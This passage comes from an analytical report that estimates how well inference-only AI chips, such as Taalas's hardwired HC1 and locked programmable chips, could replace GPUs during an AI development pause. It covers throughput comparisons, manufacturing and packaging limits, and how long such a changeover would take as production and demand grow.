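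Even among ordinary GPUs, peak arithmetic can be a misleading guide to how much work a chip does. In results Nvidia published from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, each GPU in its GB300 system produced 2,907 tokens a second when answering live requests with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, and each H200 produced 556. The newer GPU did about five times as much work, though its rated arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as high. Nvidia describes the H200 results as unverified. On an older model, Llama 2 70B, Nvidia found that the B200 did three times as much work as the H200.

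The same effect shows up across the whole stock, where agentic inference capacity has grown faster than raw computing power. The two growth rates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* imply that the average H100-equivalent in service did about 1.8 times as much agentic work at the end of a year as at the beginning. A replacement chip has to match this newer hardware, so comparing it with an actual H100 would overestimate k.

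A better method is to compare the chip's total output with that of a Blackwell GPU, such as the B200 or the one in the GB300, and multiply by 2.5 to convert the result to H100-equivalents. This slightly underestimates k where the new chips replace older GPUs, but most of the stock is recent.

### How the HC1 stores a model

Taalas's first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. It stores the weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets through the wiring pattern. To produce a chip for a different model, Taalas changes only two of the metal layers, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told the publication that a single transistor stores four bits of a weight and also does the multiplication for it, but the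 company has kept the details secret.

The HC1 stores each weight where the chip uses it, so it avoids the 2.4 milliseconds of reading in the example above. It also doesn't need the expensive stacked memory that surrounds a GPU. A smaller, rewritable SRAM memory on the same chip holds the record of the conversation.

This memory can also hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behavior. XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* infers that Taalas chips have rewritable lookup tables, which would let them run later versions of the model they were made for. That flexibility makes the chips more useful commercially, but under a pause the authorities would have to lock or remove it. Otherwise an owner could modify an approved model by loading adapters trained on another machine.

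The HC1 covers 815 square millimeters, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and contains 53 billion transistors. TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometer process, which is several years old. Bajic gives its power draw as about 200 watts, and a server with ten of the cards draws 2,500 watts. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a Taalas contractor, gives 250 watts per card, which may simply be the server's total divided by ten.

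The HC1 became famous for generating 16,960 tokens a second for one user, in a test with a 1,000-token request and a 1,000-token answer. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* reports that figure, which is 48 times the 353 it gives for a B200, and gives 1,981 for Cerebras's much larger chip. Taalas ran both the HC1 and the B200 tests itself. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* reports a much smaller advantage over the same GPU, so the ratio evidently depends on how the tester sets up the GPU.

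### Why 48 times the speed is not 48 times the work

A GPU makes up for its slow memory by serving many users at once. It reads a group of weights and applies them to the next token of perhaps 100 different answers before reading the next group. Reading the weights takes as long as it would for one user, but yields 100 tokens instead of one. Each user waits somewhat longer, but total output is much higher.

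Lambda, a cloud company, measured this total for the same Llama model. Its eight B200s produced 128,750 to 160,403 tokens a second, or about 16,000 to 20,000 per GPU, depending on how quickly the test required them to respond. One HC1 produces about as much for its single user, so its 48-fold advantage almost disappears. Multiplying the ratio of HC1 to B200 output by 2.5 gives the HC1 a k of 2.1 to 2.6.

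The two tests differed in that Lambda's GPUs had to read a news article before writing each summary. They would probably have produced more on Taalas's task, which would lower k. Taalas also compressed the weights to 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this makes the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. The second generation of the chip will use a standard 4-bit format. A government that promised people the same AI service as before would have to count any loss of quality against the chip.

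The larger uncertainty is whether an HC1 can serve several users at full speed. A token passes through the model's layers in order, so most of the chip may be idle at any moment, and other users' tokens could use the idle parts. Taalas publishes only the speed for one user, but the contractor's newsletter gives a cost of about $0.0075 per million tokens. At 17,000 tokens a second, that comes to 46 cents an hour, which is believable for a simple 200-watt card. If the chip's total output across all users were ten times as high, the same cost per token would come to $4.60 an hour, which is hard to reconcile with Taalas's claim that the system costs a twentieth as much to build. The total is therefore probably not far above 17,000 tokens a second.

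Memory also limits how many conversations the chip can hold at once. If the HC1 used one transistor for each of its 8 billion weights and all the others for SRAM, at six transistors per bit, it could store about 0.9 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 8B needs roughly 260 megabytes to store a 2,000-token conversation at 16-bit precision, or half that at 8-bit, so at most three such conversations would fit at 16-bit and seven at 8-bit. Seven users at full speed would give a k of about 17. This is an upper limit, and the real value is probably lower because the chip also needs transistors for other functions.

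A very fast chip can also lose a lot of output when it has to wait. Techzine points out that AI agents often pause for a web page or another program to respond. An HC1 with one user would lose about 8,500 tokens of output during a half-second pause, while a GPU with many users would keep working for the others.

On a small model, the HC1 does roughly the work of one B200 but has a quarter of the transistors and uses about a fifth of the power. This could make it much easier to manufacture and install than you would expect from its k.

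### Scaling up to a frontier model

The HC1 uses about 100 square millimeters of silicon per billion weights, counting the whole area of the chip. A model with a trillion weights would fill 125 of these chips. Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion weights per chip, which would cut the number to 50. The Next Platform's guess of about 35 cards for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, matches this higher density.

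Dividing a model among chips doesn't reduce the work each chip can do, as long as all of them stay busy. Taalas plans to use the chips like an assembly line, where the first chip handles the first part of the model and passes its result to the second, and so on to the last. With only one user, all but one of the chips are idle at any given time.

The Weekly Kaitchup reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek-R1. Comparing this with Nvidia's 2025 results for the same model (2,907 tokens a second per GPU for live requests and 5,842 for work without a deadline) gives a rough estimate of k. Each row below makes a different assumption about how busy 35 chips would be.

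| Assumption | Tokens per second per chip | k |
|---|---|---|
| One user at a time | 340 | 0.15–0.3 |
| Output implied by the published costs | 1,700 | 0.7–1.5 |
| One user for every chip, all at full speed | 12,000 | 5–10 |

The middle row uses the newsletter's cost estimates of 7.6 cents per million tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.75 cents for the small Llama model. If a chip costs the same to run in both cases, it produces about a tenth as many tokens on the large model. This is only an estimate, because Taalas has not published the total output of either system.

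Hardwired chips would probably have lower output on mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1, which send each token through only a few of their many specialized parts, or experts. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. On a GPU, the unused weights take up only memory, but on a hardwired chip they take up multiplying circuits, so about 95 percent of those circuits are idle for a given token. Serving many users at once would spread the work more evenly, though popular experts could still become bottlenecks.

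GPU performance also keeps improving. StorageReview reported that the output of Nvidia's GB300 system for live requests on Llama 3.1 405B rose by half between two rounds of MLPerf. Lambda got 9 percent more from its B200s through better software alone. If GPU output on DeepSeek-R1 had also risen by half, the values of k for live requests would be a third lower. Engineers can also improve a hardwired chip's software, but there is much less of it.

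### Where to keep the conversations

Long conversations are a harder problem for hardwired chips than large models are. AMD, working with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found that the record of the conversation dominates agentic coding because it grows with every step the agent takes. *Introducing ROCm™ AMD Infinity Context* (Frick and Bates, 2026) describes such records outgrowing the GPUs' own memory. Operators then have to move some of the data to ordinary server memory or disks, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

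DeepSeek-R1 stores its record of a conversation compactly, in about 70 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. A 2,000-token chat takes up 0.14 gigabytes, so 35 such chats would need about 5 gigabytes. But an agent with 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes. If each of the 35 chips had the HC1's theoretical maximum of 0.9 gigabytes, together they could store four conversations of that length. A single GPU in the GB300 has 279 gigabytes. The highest values of k are therefore realistic for short chats but not for long agent tasks, unless Taalas adds external memory and gives up some of the simplicity that makes its chips cheap.

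Several companies and analysts would solve this by pairing the fixed chips with GPUs. XPU.pub suggests that GPUs could process the requests and Taalas chips produce the answers. Jon Peddie Research describes a proposal from the commentator Yao Jinxin to put only a model's experts on fixed chips and use a programmable accelerator to manage the conversation.

These combinations make sense commercially, but the GPUs in them could still train models. Under a hardwired pause, the companion chip would also have to be inference-only, probably a restricted programmable chip. The k of a hardwired chip would then apply only to its share of the work, and operators would need enough companion chips to do the rest.

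### When demand for a model falls

A GPU can switch to another model within minutes, while a hardwired chip sits idle when demand for its model falls. Suppose people use two approved models, and each needs 60 chips at its busiest hour and 40 when the other is busiest. Serving both would take 100 programmable chips or 120 hardwired ones, which lowers k by a sixth.

A lasting change in demand would waste more capacity. If a third of a model's users moved to another one, a third of its chips would become useless, and a k of 3 would fall to 2 for that model's chips. The operators would also need new chips for the model that gained the users, which Taalas says take about two months to produce.

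According to XPU.pub, the risk of obsolescence outweighs the gains from hardwiring in most ordinary computing. Hardwired chips usually become obsolete because developers release better models every few months, which a pause would stop. Techzine similarly lists legislation and the industry's interest in slowing down as reasons to stay with one model for longer. Even during a pause, users might gradually find that one approved model suits them better than another, and if the authorities withdrew a flawed model, all of its chips would lose their value at once.

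Hardwiring suits a few popular models best. Existing GPUs also run thousands of less popular models for smaller customers, and few of those models have enough users to justify their own chips. Their customers would have to accept a popular model or use a programmable chip.

### Programmable inference chips

A programmable chip avoids this waste because it can load a different model. Designs vary mainly in where they keep the weights. The Groq 3 LPU keeps them in its fast built-in memory, so at 4 bits per weight a trillion-weight model needs about 1,000 of the chips, or four full racks, not counting the memory needed for conversations. Nvidia intends the chip to work alongside its GPUs, which process the request and handle the part of each step that uses the earlier conversation, while the Groq chips run the model's experts.

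Nvidia expects this pairing to produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier GB200 system. But that figure is for a two-trillion-weight model that answers each user at about 400 tokens a second. GPUs are inefficient at that speed because they can serve few people at once. Nvidia still recommends GPUs for large volumes of less urgent work, so an operator who only had to maintain today's service would gain much less. Based on its rated arithmetic speed, a Groq chip working without GPUs might have a k of about 0.6, though the true value could easily be half or twice that.

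Google's TPUs use external memory, as GPUs do, and their output is much closer to a GPU's. At 20 tokens a second per user, Google's Ironwood TPU handled a total of 9,364 tokens a second, including the tokens it read, compared with 8,903 for the Nvidia chip, according to SemiAnalysis. Nvidia was ahead at most other speeds, and the TPU's main advantage was its lower cost. A restricted chip with similar circuits would have a k of about 2.5. That is also a reasonable first guess for newer programmable inference chips such as Google's TPU 8i and OpenAI's Jalapeño, though either could do better because its design is newer.

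Scher and Thiergart warn that buyers could repurpose some inference chips for training. That warning applies to this group in particular, so each of these chips would need a lock. The lock's security hardware would take up some space and power. If it reduced the chip's output by 10 percent, k would fall from 2.5 to about 2.3.

### What AMD and Google are planning

Large chip companies have begun to take model-specific hardware seriously. On August 6, 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas and said it would combine the startup's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. The companies did not disclose the price and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter, subject to regulatory approval, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). AMD's money and manufacturing experience could help turn the HC1 from a demonstration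 into a product. ServeTheHome considers the biggest open questions to be how quickly that happens and whether single-model chips can win enough of the market. AMD also plans a mixed system that includes GPUs, and a hardwired pause would have to avoid that arrangement.

*Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* (Woo and Liu, July 2026) reported that Google was working on a server chip, informally called Frozen v2, with the blueprint of its Gemini model built in. Engineers projected 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs, and Google hoped to deploy the chip as soon as 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. If a Frozen chip used as much power as a TPU with a k of 2.5, its own k would be 15 to 25. This estimate relies on a projection for an unfinished design. Quartz (2026) reported that Google still regarded the project as exploratory and expected to make far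 fewer of these chips than TPUs.

Frozen v2 might not qualify as inference-only. Google had not settled how much of the model to hardwire, and the chip is supposed to support future versions of Gemini with the same basic structure. If the weights stay in rewritable memory, an owner could load a newly trained model of the same structure, and the chip would need a lock just as a TPU would.

### A range for each design

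The values below count total work when users are served at roughly today's speeds. They are estimates calculated from the figures above, and no manufacturer has published a value of k for its chip.

| Design | Low k | Central k | High k | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired chip, small model | 2 | 2.5 | 17 | How many users the chip can serve at once |
| Hardwired chip, part of a large model | 1 | 3 | 10 | Whether all the chips stay busy, and the length of conversations |
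| Restricted programmable chip similar to a current GPU or TPU | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3 | The cost of the lock and the quality of the memory |
| Restricted chip similar to the Groq 3 LPU, without GPUs | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | How well it handles long requests and conversations |

For large models, the value of 3 is roughly the geometric mean of the low value, 1, and the high value, 10. The costs in the newsletter suggest a value closer to 1. Either a better way of storing conversations or enough short chats to keep every chip busy would raise k.

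The central values for the hardwired chips and the GPU-like programmable chip are close, so the choice of design hardly changes the number of chips needed. It has more effect on how hard each chip is to make, because a GPU-like chip needs stacked memory and a recent manufacturing process, while the HC1 needs neither.

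## How many inference-only chips could be made and installed each month?

The first large batches of inference-only chips could probably be in service about 18 months after the decision, and operators could then install around 800,000 chips a month. Each month's chips would take over the work of roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about half the computing power that chipmakers now sell. The estimate assumes a GPU-like chip with a lock, made on the lines that now produce GPUs. Hardwired chips might arrive sooner and need fewer scarce parts, but Taalas has not yet shown that it can make them in large numbers.

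### How long a new chip takes

Engineers design a chip's circuits and test them in simulation, then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, the patterned plates it uses to print each layer of the chip onto a silicon wafer. A finished wafer holds dozens of copies of the chip, called dies. Dies that pass testing go into packages, often with memory. Server makers mount the packages on boards and build the boards into racks, which operators install and load with software.

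OpenAI (2026) says its programmable inference chip, Jalapeño, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes no advanced chip has been faster. Consistent with this, Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the company halved the usual development time with the help of AI. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months because they start from when the team was hired in mid-2024.

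Tape-out came in November 2025, and the first chips reached the laboratory about six months later. OpenAI planned an initial deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output late in the year. On that schedule, even this very fast project would take about two and a half years to approach volume production, and design accounts for only about half of that time.

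Nvidia or Google could save time by adding a lock to a chip that already works and keeping most of its circuits, packaging and software. The table gives estimated durations for this route and for a hardwired chip whose base design is already known to work. Only the six-month figure for tape-out to samples comes directly from Jalapeño.

| Stage | Existing chip with a lock (months) | Hardwired chip (months) | Monthly limit |
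|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | 6 | 3 | None, done once per design |
| Masks and first samples | 6 | 3 | None, done once per design |
| Volume wafer production | 3 | 3 | Wafers available on the right process |
| Packaging and memory | 1 | 1 | About 1.5 million GPU-like chips, and far less restrictive for hardwired ones |
| Server assembly and shipping | 1 | 1 | About 1.5 million chips at today's rate |
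| Installation and software | 1 | 1 | About 1.5 million chips at today's rate |
| Total | 18 | 12 | |

These lead times include the month needed to install the first delivery, to keep the formula simple. The 1.5 million figure is today's output of 3.8 million H100-equivalents a month, converted to chips as powerful as a Blackwell GPU.

The 18 months include no time to fix a serious mistake. Manufacturers would have to order the wafers for volume production when the first samples arrived, before they had finished testing those samples. If a tester then found a way around the lock, the wafers would be useless and corrected masks would add about six months. Revisions are common even without a security flaw. OpenAI had a second version of Jalapeño in the factory nine months after the first tape-out, mainly to improve its efficiency.

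Other accounts are less optimistic about hardware in general. Techzine says that designing and testing a chip, then manufacturing it at scale, takes many months and often years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to control AI chips, quotes a warning that replacing old accelerators with new ones takes even longer than designing and manufacturing the new ones. Part of that delay is commercial, since owners normally keep a chip as long as it earns money. A government order could remove that part, but it wouldn't speed up manufacturing.

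### Taalas's two-layer method

Taalas avoids most of the design work because only two of a chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). This matters most for large models. A trillion-weight model spread over 50 different chips would need 5,000 masks if each chip had its own set of 100, but only 198 if the chips shared 98 masks and each had two of its own.

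The Chinese design study *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* puts the cost of a full set of masks for a 5-nanometer chip at about $30 million. Its design spreads a model with 120 billion weights over 16 chips that share 60 of their 70 masks. The study estimates one-off costs of $184 million for the first version and $44 million for putting new weights into the same design. Governments could easily afford this for a handful of approved models.

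Accounts differ on what Taalas's two months cover. The Next Platform reports that customers can go from a model's weights to working cards in that time, while SiliconANGLE describes the two months as the tape-out time, which would exclude manufacturing. An advanced wafer usually spends about three months in the factory, so two months to working cards is believable only if the factory stocks partly finished wafers that lack just the layers containing the weights.

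Such a stock would be useful in a changeover because factories could start on the common layers on the day of the decision, while the authorities were still choosing which models to approve. But two months is the delay for a new model, not a production rate. Once a factory had used up its partly finished wafers, its output would depend on how many new wafers it started each month.

Nobody has demonstrated the method at volume. SiliconANGLE calls the HC1 a test chip, and Taalas released its Llama model as a beta service. Bajic scheduled a mid-sized model on the same platform for the spring of 2026 and a frontier model on the second-generation chip, HC2, for the winter. The Next Platform suggests customers might sensibly order a few hundred thousand to a few million chips, but this guess about demand doesn't show that Taalas, which had 25 employees at the time, could supply them, although AMD's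 resources should help.

A large model that needs many different chips is harder to supply than one that fits on a single chip, because the factory has to make every type in matching numbers. If a server needs 50 different chips, a bad batch of one type would delay complete systems even if there were plenty of the other 49.

### Packaging and memory limits

Programmable chips with external memory need the same scarce inputs as GPUs. The best known of these inputs is CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting a processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of fine wiring. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting, estimates TSMC's capacity at 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026) writes in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that the industry expects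 at least 200,000 in 2027.

If nearly all of today's AI chips pass through these lines, 1.5 million Blackwell-size chips a month is about 12 per wafer. TSMC can't get many more chips from each wafer by reducing waste, because more than 98 percent of its CoWoS packages already work (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*).

There is almost no spare capacity. In July, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that CoWoS remained "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes were also in short supply two months later, and that Nvidia and Apple held most of the advanced capacity, although Amazon had recently secured more for its own chips.

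Makers of packaging equipment need at least seven to nine months to deliver it. Machines ordered on the day of the decision would arrive well before the first locked chips, so any extra capacity would help from the first chip deliveries. Other companies could also take some of the work. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shortage has already pushed orders towards other foundries and packaging firms. Intel offers a competing packaging method, but chips designed for CoWoS would probably need changes to use it.

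HBM is just as important. A GPU in Nvidia's GB300 system has 279 gigabytes of it, so making 1.5 million chips a month with the same amount would take about 420 million gigabytes a month. Memory makers have little to spare. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Samsung has committed 70 percent of its memory capacity until 2031 while Nvidia still faces shortages. If locked chips had the same memory as GPUs and replaced them on the production line, they wouldn't increase the total needed.

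Hardwired chips like the HC1 avoid both limits, so their output depends mainly on the supply of ordinary wafers for TSMC's older 6-nanometer process. If a service also used companion chips with HBM to store long conversations, it would again face some of the shortage.

### From wafers to installed chips

A factory could fit about 63 whole HC1 chips on a standard wafer, which is 300 millimeters across. Dividing the wafer's area of about 70,700 square millimeters by the HC1's 815 square millimeters gives 87, but chips at the round edge would be incomplete.

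Tiny defects ruin some of these. A simple model of yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the average number of defects per square centimeter. Taalas has not published its yield. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a plausible value for a mature process, the HC1's yield would be e^(−0.815), or 44 percent.

The example below assumes TSMC provides 50,000 wafers a month and 5 percent of the good dies are lost in packaging, testing and shipping. It uses the k of 3 estimated earlier for a hardwired chip holding part of a large model, and assumes this chip has the HC1's size and yield.

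| Step | Calculation | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Assumed | 50,000 |
| Whole dies | 50,000 × 63 | 3.2 million |
| Good dies | 44% of whole dies | 1.4 million |
| Installed chips | 95% of good dies | 1.3 million |
| Work taken over | 1.3 million × 3 | 4 million H100-equivalents |

The inference-only chips made each month would take over slightly more work than the GPUs now sold in a month can do. Moving the work of all 20 million H100-equivalents in the central estimate to these chips would take only about 250,000 wafers. If k were 1, each month's chips would replace only 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and the changeover would need three times as many wafers.

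The yield could be better than 44 percent, because a few wrong weights among billions would hardly affect a model's answers. A chip with a defect in its stored weights might still be usable, though a fault in the control circuits would ruin it. HC2 might use a newer process than HC1 to reach its higher density, and would then compete for scarcer wafers.

The number of wafers is the least certain part of the example. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for the 6-nanometer process. Other customers use that process for products such as networking chips and game consoles. Some of those customers would probably have to wait, and governments would have to compensate them or order TSMC to give the inference-only chips priority.

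### What stopping GPU production would free

Ending GPU production would free almost everything needed to make a locked GPU-like chip, including advanced wafers, CoWoS lines, HBM and server factories. If the new chip had 92 percent of a Blackwell GPU's output (a k of 2.3 instead of 2.5), the converted lines could eventually replace 3.5 million H100-equivalents a month.

Stopping GPU production wouldn't free the advanced wafers that Apple uses for phones and computers. It also wouldn't add much 6-nanometer capacity for hardwired chips, because current GPUs use newer processes. Factories couldn't convert wafers that already had GPU circuits on them. With three months of production in progress, about 11 million H100-equivalents of partly finished GPUs would be in the factories on the day of the decision. Governments would have to either scrap these or let companies finish them and add to the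 number of training-capable chips.

If GPU production stopped at once and inference-only chips took 18 months to arrive, the industry's most valuable production lines would be mostly idle for over a year. TSMC and the memory companies would look for other customers, and might sign contracts that lasted beyond the 18 months. Governments would probably have to pay them to keep the lines ready for inference-only chips.

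Memory makers could keep producing HBM during the wait and stockpile it. Chipmakers would then begin with many months' supply, and memory would no longer limit the first deliveries. This would work only if the new chips used the same generation of HBM as the stockpile, so their designers would have to choose the generation early.

### Reusing existing data centers

Normally, a lack of power often delays the installation of new AI chips. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is limited by data-center power, not by money or floor space, and that connecting a site to the grid often takes longer than building it. A changeover would largely avoid this problem because operators could use their existing sites.

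Operators could switch off the chips used for research and training, install the new chips in their place, move users over and then shut down the chips that had been serving them. In the central estimate, the first step would free enough power, cooling and space for as much hardware as is currently serving users. The freed capacity wouldn't match every company's needs, because some companies have far more training capacity than others and would need to rent out their empty halls.

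The replacements should also need less power than the chips they replace. A Jalapeño system with 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. If locked chips drew the same power and had a k of 2.3, 8.7 million of them could do the work of 20 million H100s using about 11 gigawatts. Jalapeño did more work per watt than Blackwell GPUs in almost every setting in OpenAI's tests, which Shan and colleagues checked in OpenAI's laboratory. Hardwired chips with a k of 3 would need less than 2 gigawatts for the same work if each drew 250 watts, as the HC1 does (including a share of the server).

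The cooling required depends on the chip's design. Racks as powerful as Jalapeño's would suit halls that already have liquid cooling for recent GPUs. The HC1 doesn't need liquid cooling, so operators could put it in older buildings. Stevens (2026) likewise reports in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware* that low-power inference chips fit the air-cooled racks many companies own. A hall built for liquid-cooled GPUs may not have enough airflow for air-cooled servers in every rack, but the new servers would produce much less heat in total.

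Operators that do need new space may be able to get it quickly. Positron AI, which makes inference servers, says modular data centers can be running models 90 to 120 days after a site has land and power (Knight, 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*). This is a vendor's claim, and it excludes the time needed to get power, which is usually the slow part.

Installation crews are unlikely to be the main limit. They already install millions of H100-equivalents each month, and in a changeover they could work in finished buildings, though they would also have to remove old racks. Software should cause little delay for a locked version of a familiar GPU, but a new chip is harder to deploy. OpenAI is still collecting reliability data on Jalapeño with its data-center partners, and its next goal is to deploy 100 megawatts of the chips, or about 80,000. At a k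 of 2.5, those chips would take over 1 percent of the work in the central estimate.

### China's capacity to make its own

China would have great difficulty replacing its chips with locked versions of Huawei's. In late 2025, Huawei was making about 44,000 H100-equivalents a month. At that rate, it would need nearly four years to replace the 2 million that probably serve users in China, though its output may have grown since then.

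Hardwired chips could suit China better. *AI baked into silicon*, an essay on the HC1, points out that the chip uses manufacturing methods a few generations old, so Chinese factories might be able to make similar chips. These chips also wouldn't need HBM, which Huawei has struggled to obtain.

Chinese factories can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print a few layers of its 6-nanometer chips, so the HC1 would need some redesign. The factories would have to use older machines and accept a less dense chip or a lower yield. The 16-chip design from the Chinese researchers assumes a 5-nanometer process that also depends on extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it would need larger changes.

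Even modest production might be enough. If Chinese factories set aside 5,000 wafers a month and got 15 good chips from each (both figures are invented), they would make 75,000 chips a month. At a k of 3, those chips would replace the 2 million H100-equivalents in about nine months. Other governments would then want inspectors in the factories, because a line that can make hardwired chips can also make training chips.

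If China bought its chips from TSMC instead, factory inspections would be simpler, but its AI services would depend on Taiwan. China would also have to check that the chips contained no hidden way for another government to turn them off.

### A range for the lead time and the monthly rate

The table gives three cases for a programmable chip with a k of 2.3. Relative output (f) is measured against today's 3.8 million H100-equivalents a month.

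| Case | Lead time (L) | Chips installed each month | Installation rate (m) | Relative output (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12 months | 1.5 million | 3.5 million | 0.9 |
| Central | 18 months | 800,000 | 1.8 million | 0.5 |
| Slow | 36 months | 200,000 | 0.5 million | 0.1 |

In the central case, Nvidia has a locked chip ready first. It accounts for about two thirds of current output, or a million Blackwell-size chips a month, and its suppliers reach 80 percent of that rate in the first months. The fast case requires all the large chipmakers to switch at the same time. It also assumes that their existing chips have security hardware good enough for the lock, which saves the six months of design.

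The slow case follows the example of Jalapeño and assumes a new design, with time for at least one correction. It also assumes 200,000 chips a month, which is three quarters of the rate at which Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs in mid-2026. A first-generation chip could easily start more slowly, but governments would presumably give it priority over other products.

Hardwired chips could add to any of these rates because they don't compete for the same inputs. If TSMC could supply 50,000 wafers a month and k were 3, hardwired chips would more than double the installation rate even in the fast case. The table leaves them out because no one has yet produced them at volume and measured how much work they do on a large model.

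## How do production growth and rising demand change the estimate?

With the central figures above, the changeover would take about 29 months if production and demand for AI stayed constant. Growing production alone would shorten it to about 26 months. If demand also doubled every 18 months, the changeover would take about 38 months. If demand doubled every nine months instead, it would never finish unless governments limited use. These calculations are independent of the research paper that Krueger co-wrote, and any sensitivity analysis in that paper should take priority over them.

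### When production grows

Suppose the installation rate starts at m₀ and grows continuously at a rate of g per month. After t months it has reached m₀e^(gt), and the new chips have taken over a total of

m₀(e^(gt) − 1)/g

H100-equivalents of work. The changeover ends when this total equals uS, the work that has to move. Solving for t and adding the lead time gives

T = L + ln(1 + g·uS/m₀)/g

Juniewicz and You estimate that AI chip sales double every nine months, which corresponds to g = ln 2/9 = 0.077, or about 8 percent a month. The table shows how growth at that rate would change the estimate if the new chips had to replace the entire stock (u = 1), which again equals 13 months of today's output.

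| Relative output at the start (f) | Months after lead time, constant output | Months after lead time, output doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 52 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 31 |

The estimate in the first row is nine months because, when output doubles every nine months, each nine-month period produces as much as all the earlier ones combined. The next nine months of production would therefore match everything the industry has ever made.

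Production growth shortens replacement most when production starts slowly. Starting at a tenth of the rate makes replacement take ten times as long if output stays constant, but only about three and a half times as long if output grows, because most of the replacement chips are then made near the end, when the factories are much bigger.

In the central case, the new chips must take over 20 million H100-equivalents of work, at an initial rate of about 1.8 million a month. Growth in that rate shortens the replacement period after the lead time from 11 months to 8. If operators could install only 200,000 chips a month at first, as in the slow case, growth would shorten the period from 43 months to 19.

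### Could output double every nine months?

In the central case, the industry could probably raise output of inference-only chips from 800,000 a month to about 1.5 million by the end of the eight months, because factories would only have to finish converting existing production lines. The industry already makes the equivalent of 1.5 million Blackwell GPUs a month.

If the changeover started at today's full output, the industry would need new factories or more powerful chips to keep doubling that output. Recent growth has come mostly from more powerful chips, but a locked chip with a fixed design would not become more powerful, and the changeover might be over before a second generation was ready. If output grew by only 20 percent a year, g would be about 0.015, and the results would be close to those for constant output.

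New factories would also take time. The essay *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026) points to serious bottlenecks in the AI chip supply chain.

Production of a single type of chip can grow much faster than the whole industry's output. Somala and You reported that Broadcom doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments in one quarter. If output of a locked chip started at 200,000 a month and doubled every three months until it filled the existing production lines, replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents would take about 11 months instead of 19. But the TPU was an established product, and part of the increase came from a switch to more powerful models, so that quarter is weak evidence of how fast production of a new chip with an untested lock could grow.

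Money is not the main obstacle at present. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* puts combined 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $700 billion, most of it for AI. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing growth.

A pause could slow the growth in chip orders. Companies now buy chips to earn more, but in a changeover they would be replacing chips that already work. Investors who had hoped for better models might also withdraw. Governments might have to pay for a large part of the new hardware to keep orders growing.

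### When demand grows too

If demand grows continuously at a rate of h per month, the work to be moved is no longer fixed. After T months it has reached uSe^(hT). Leaving out the lead time, and with a stock equal to 13 months of output and g at 0.077, the changeover ends when

f(e^(gT) − 1) = ue^(hT)

The left side is the work the new chips can do and the right side is demand, both as multiples of the present stock. The next table applies this to a case where 60 percent of the stock serves users (u = 0.6) and production doubles every nine months.

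| Relative output at the start (f) | Months, flat demand | Months, demand also doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 10 | Never |
| 0.1 | 25 | Never |

When demand and production grow at the same rate, the changeover never ends if f is no greater than u, because a new chip can replace an old one only if it isn't needed to meet new demand. If the stock equals 13 months of output and demand grows about 8 percent a month, demand rises in the first month by u times today's monthly output of chips. The new chips add f times that output. If f equals u, the extra demand takes up every new chip, and the old chips stay as busy as before. The same is true in later months because both amounts grow at the same rate.

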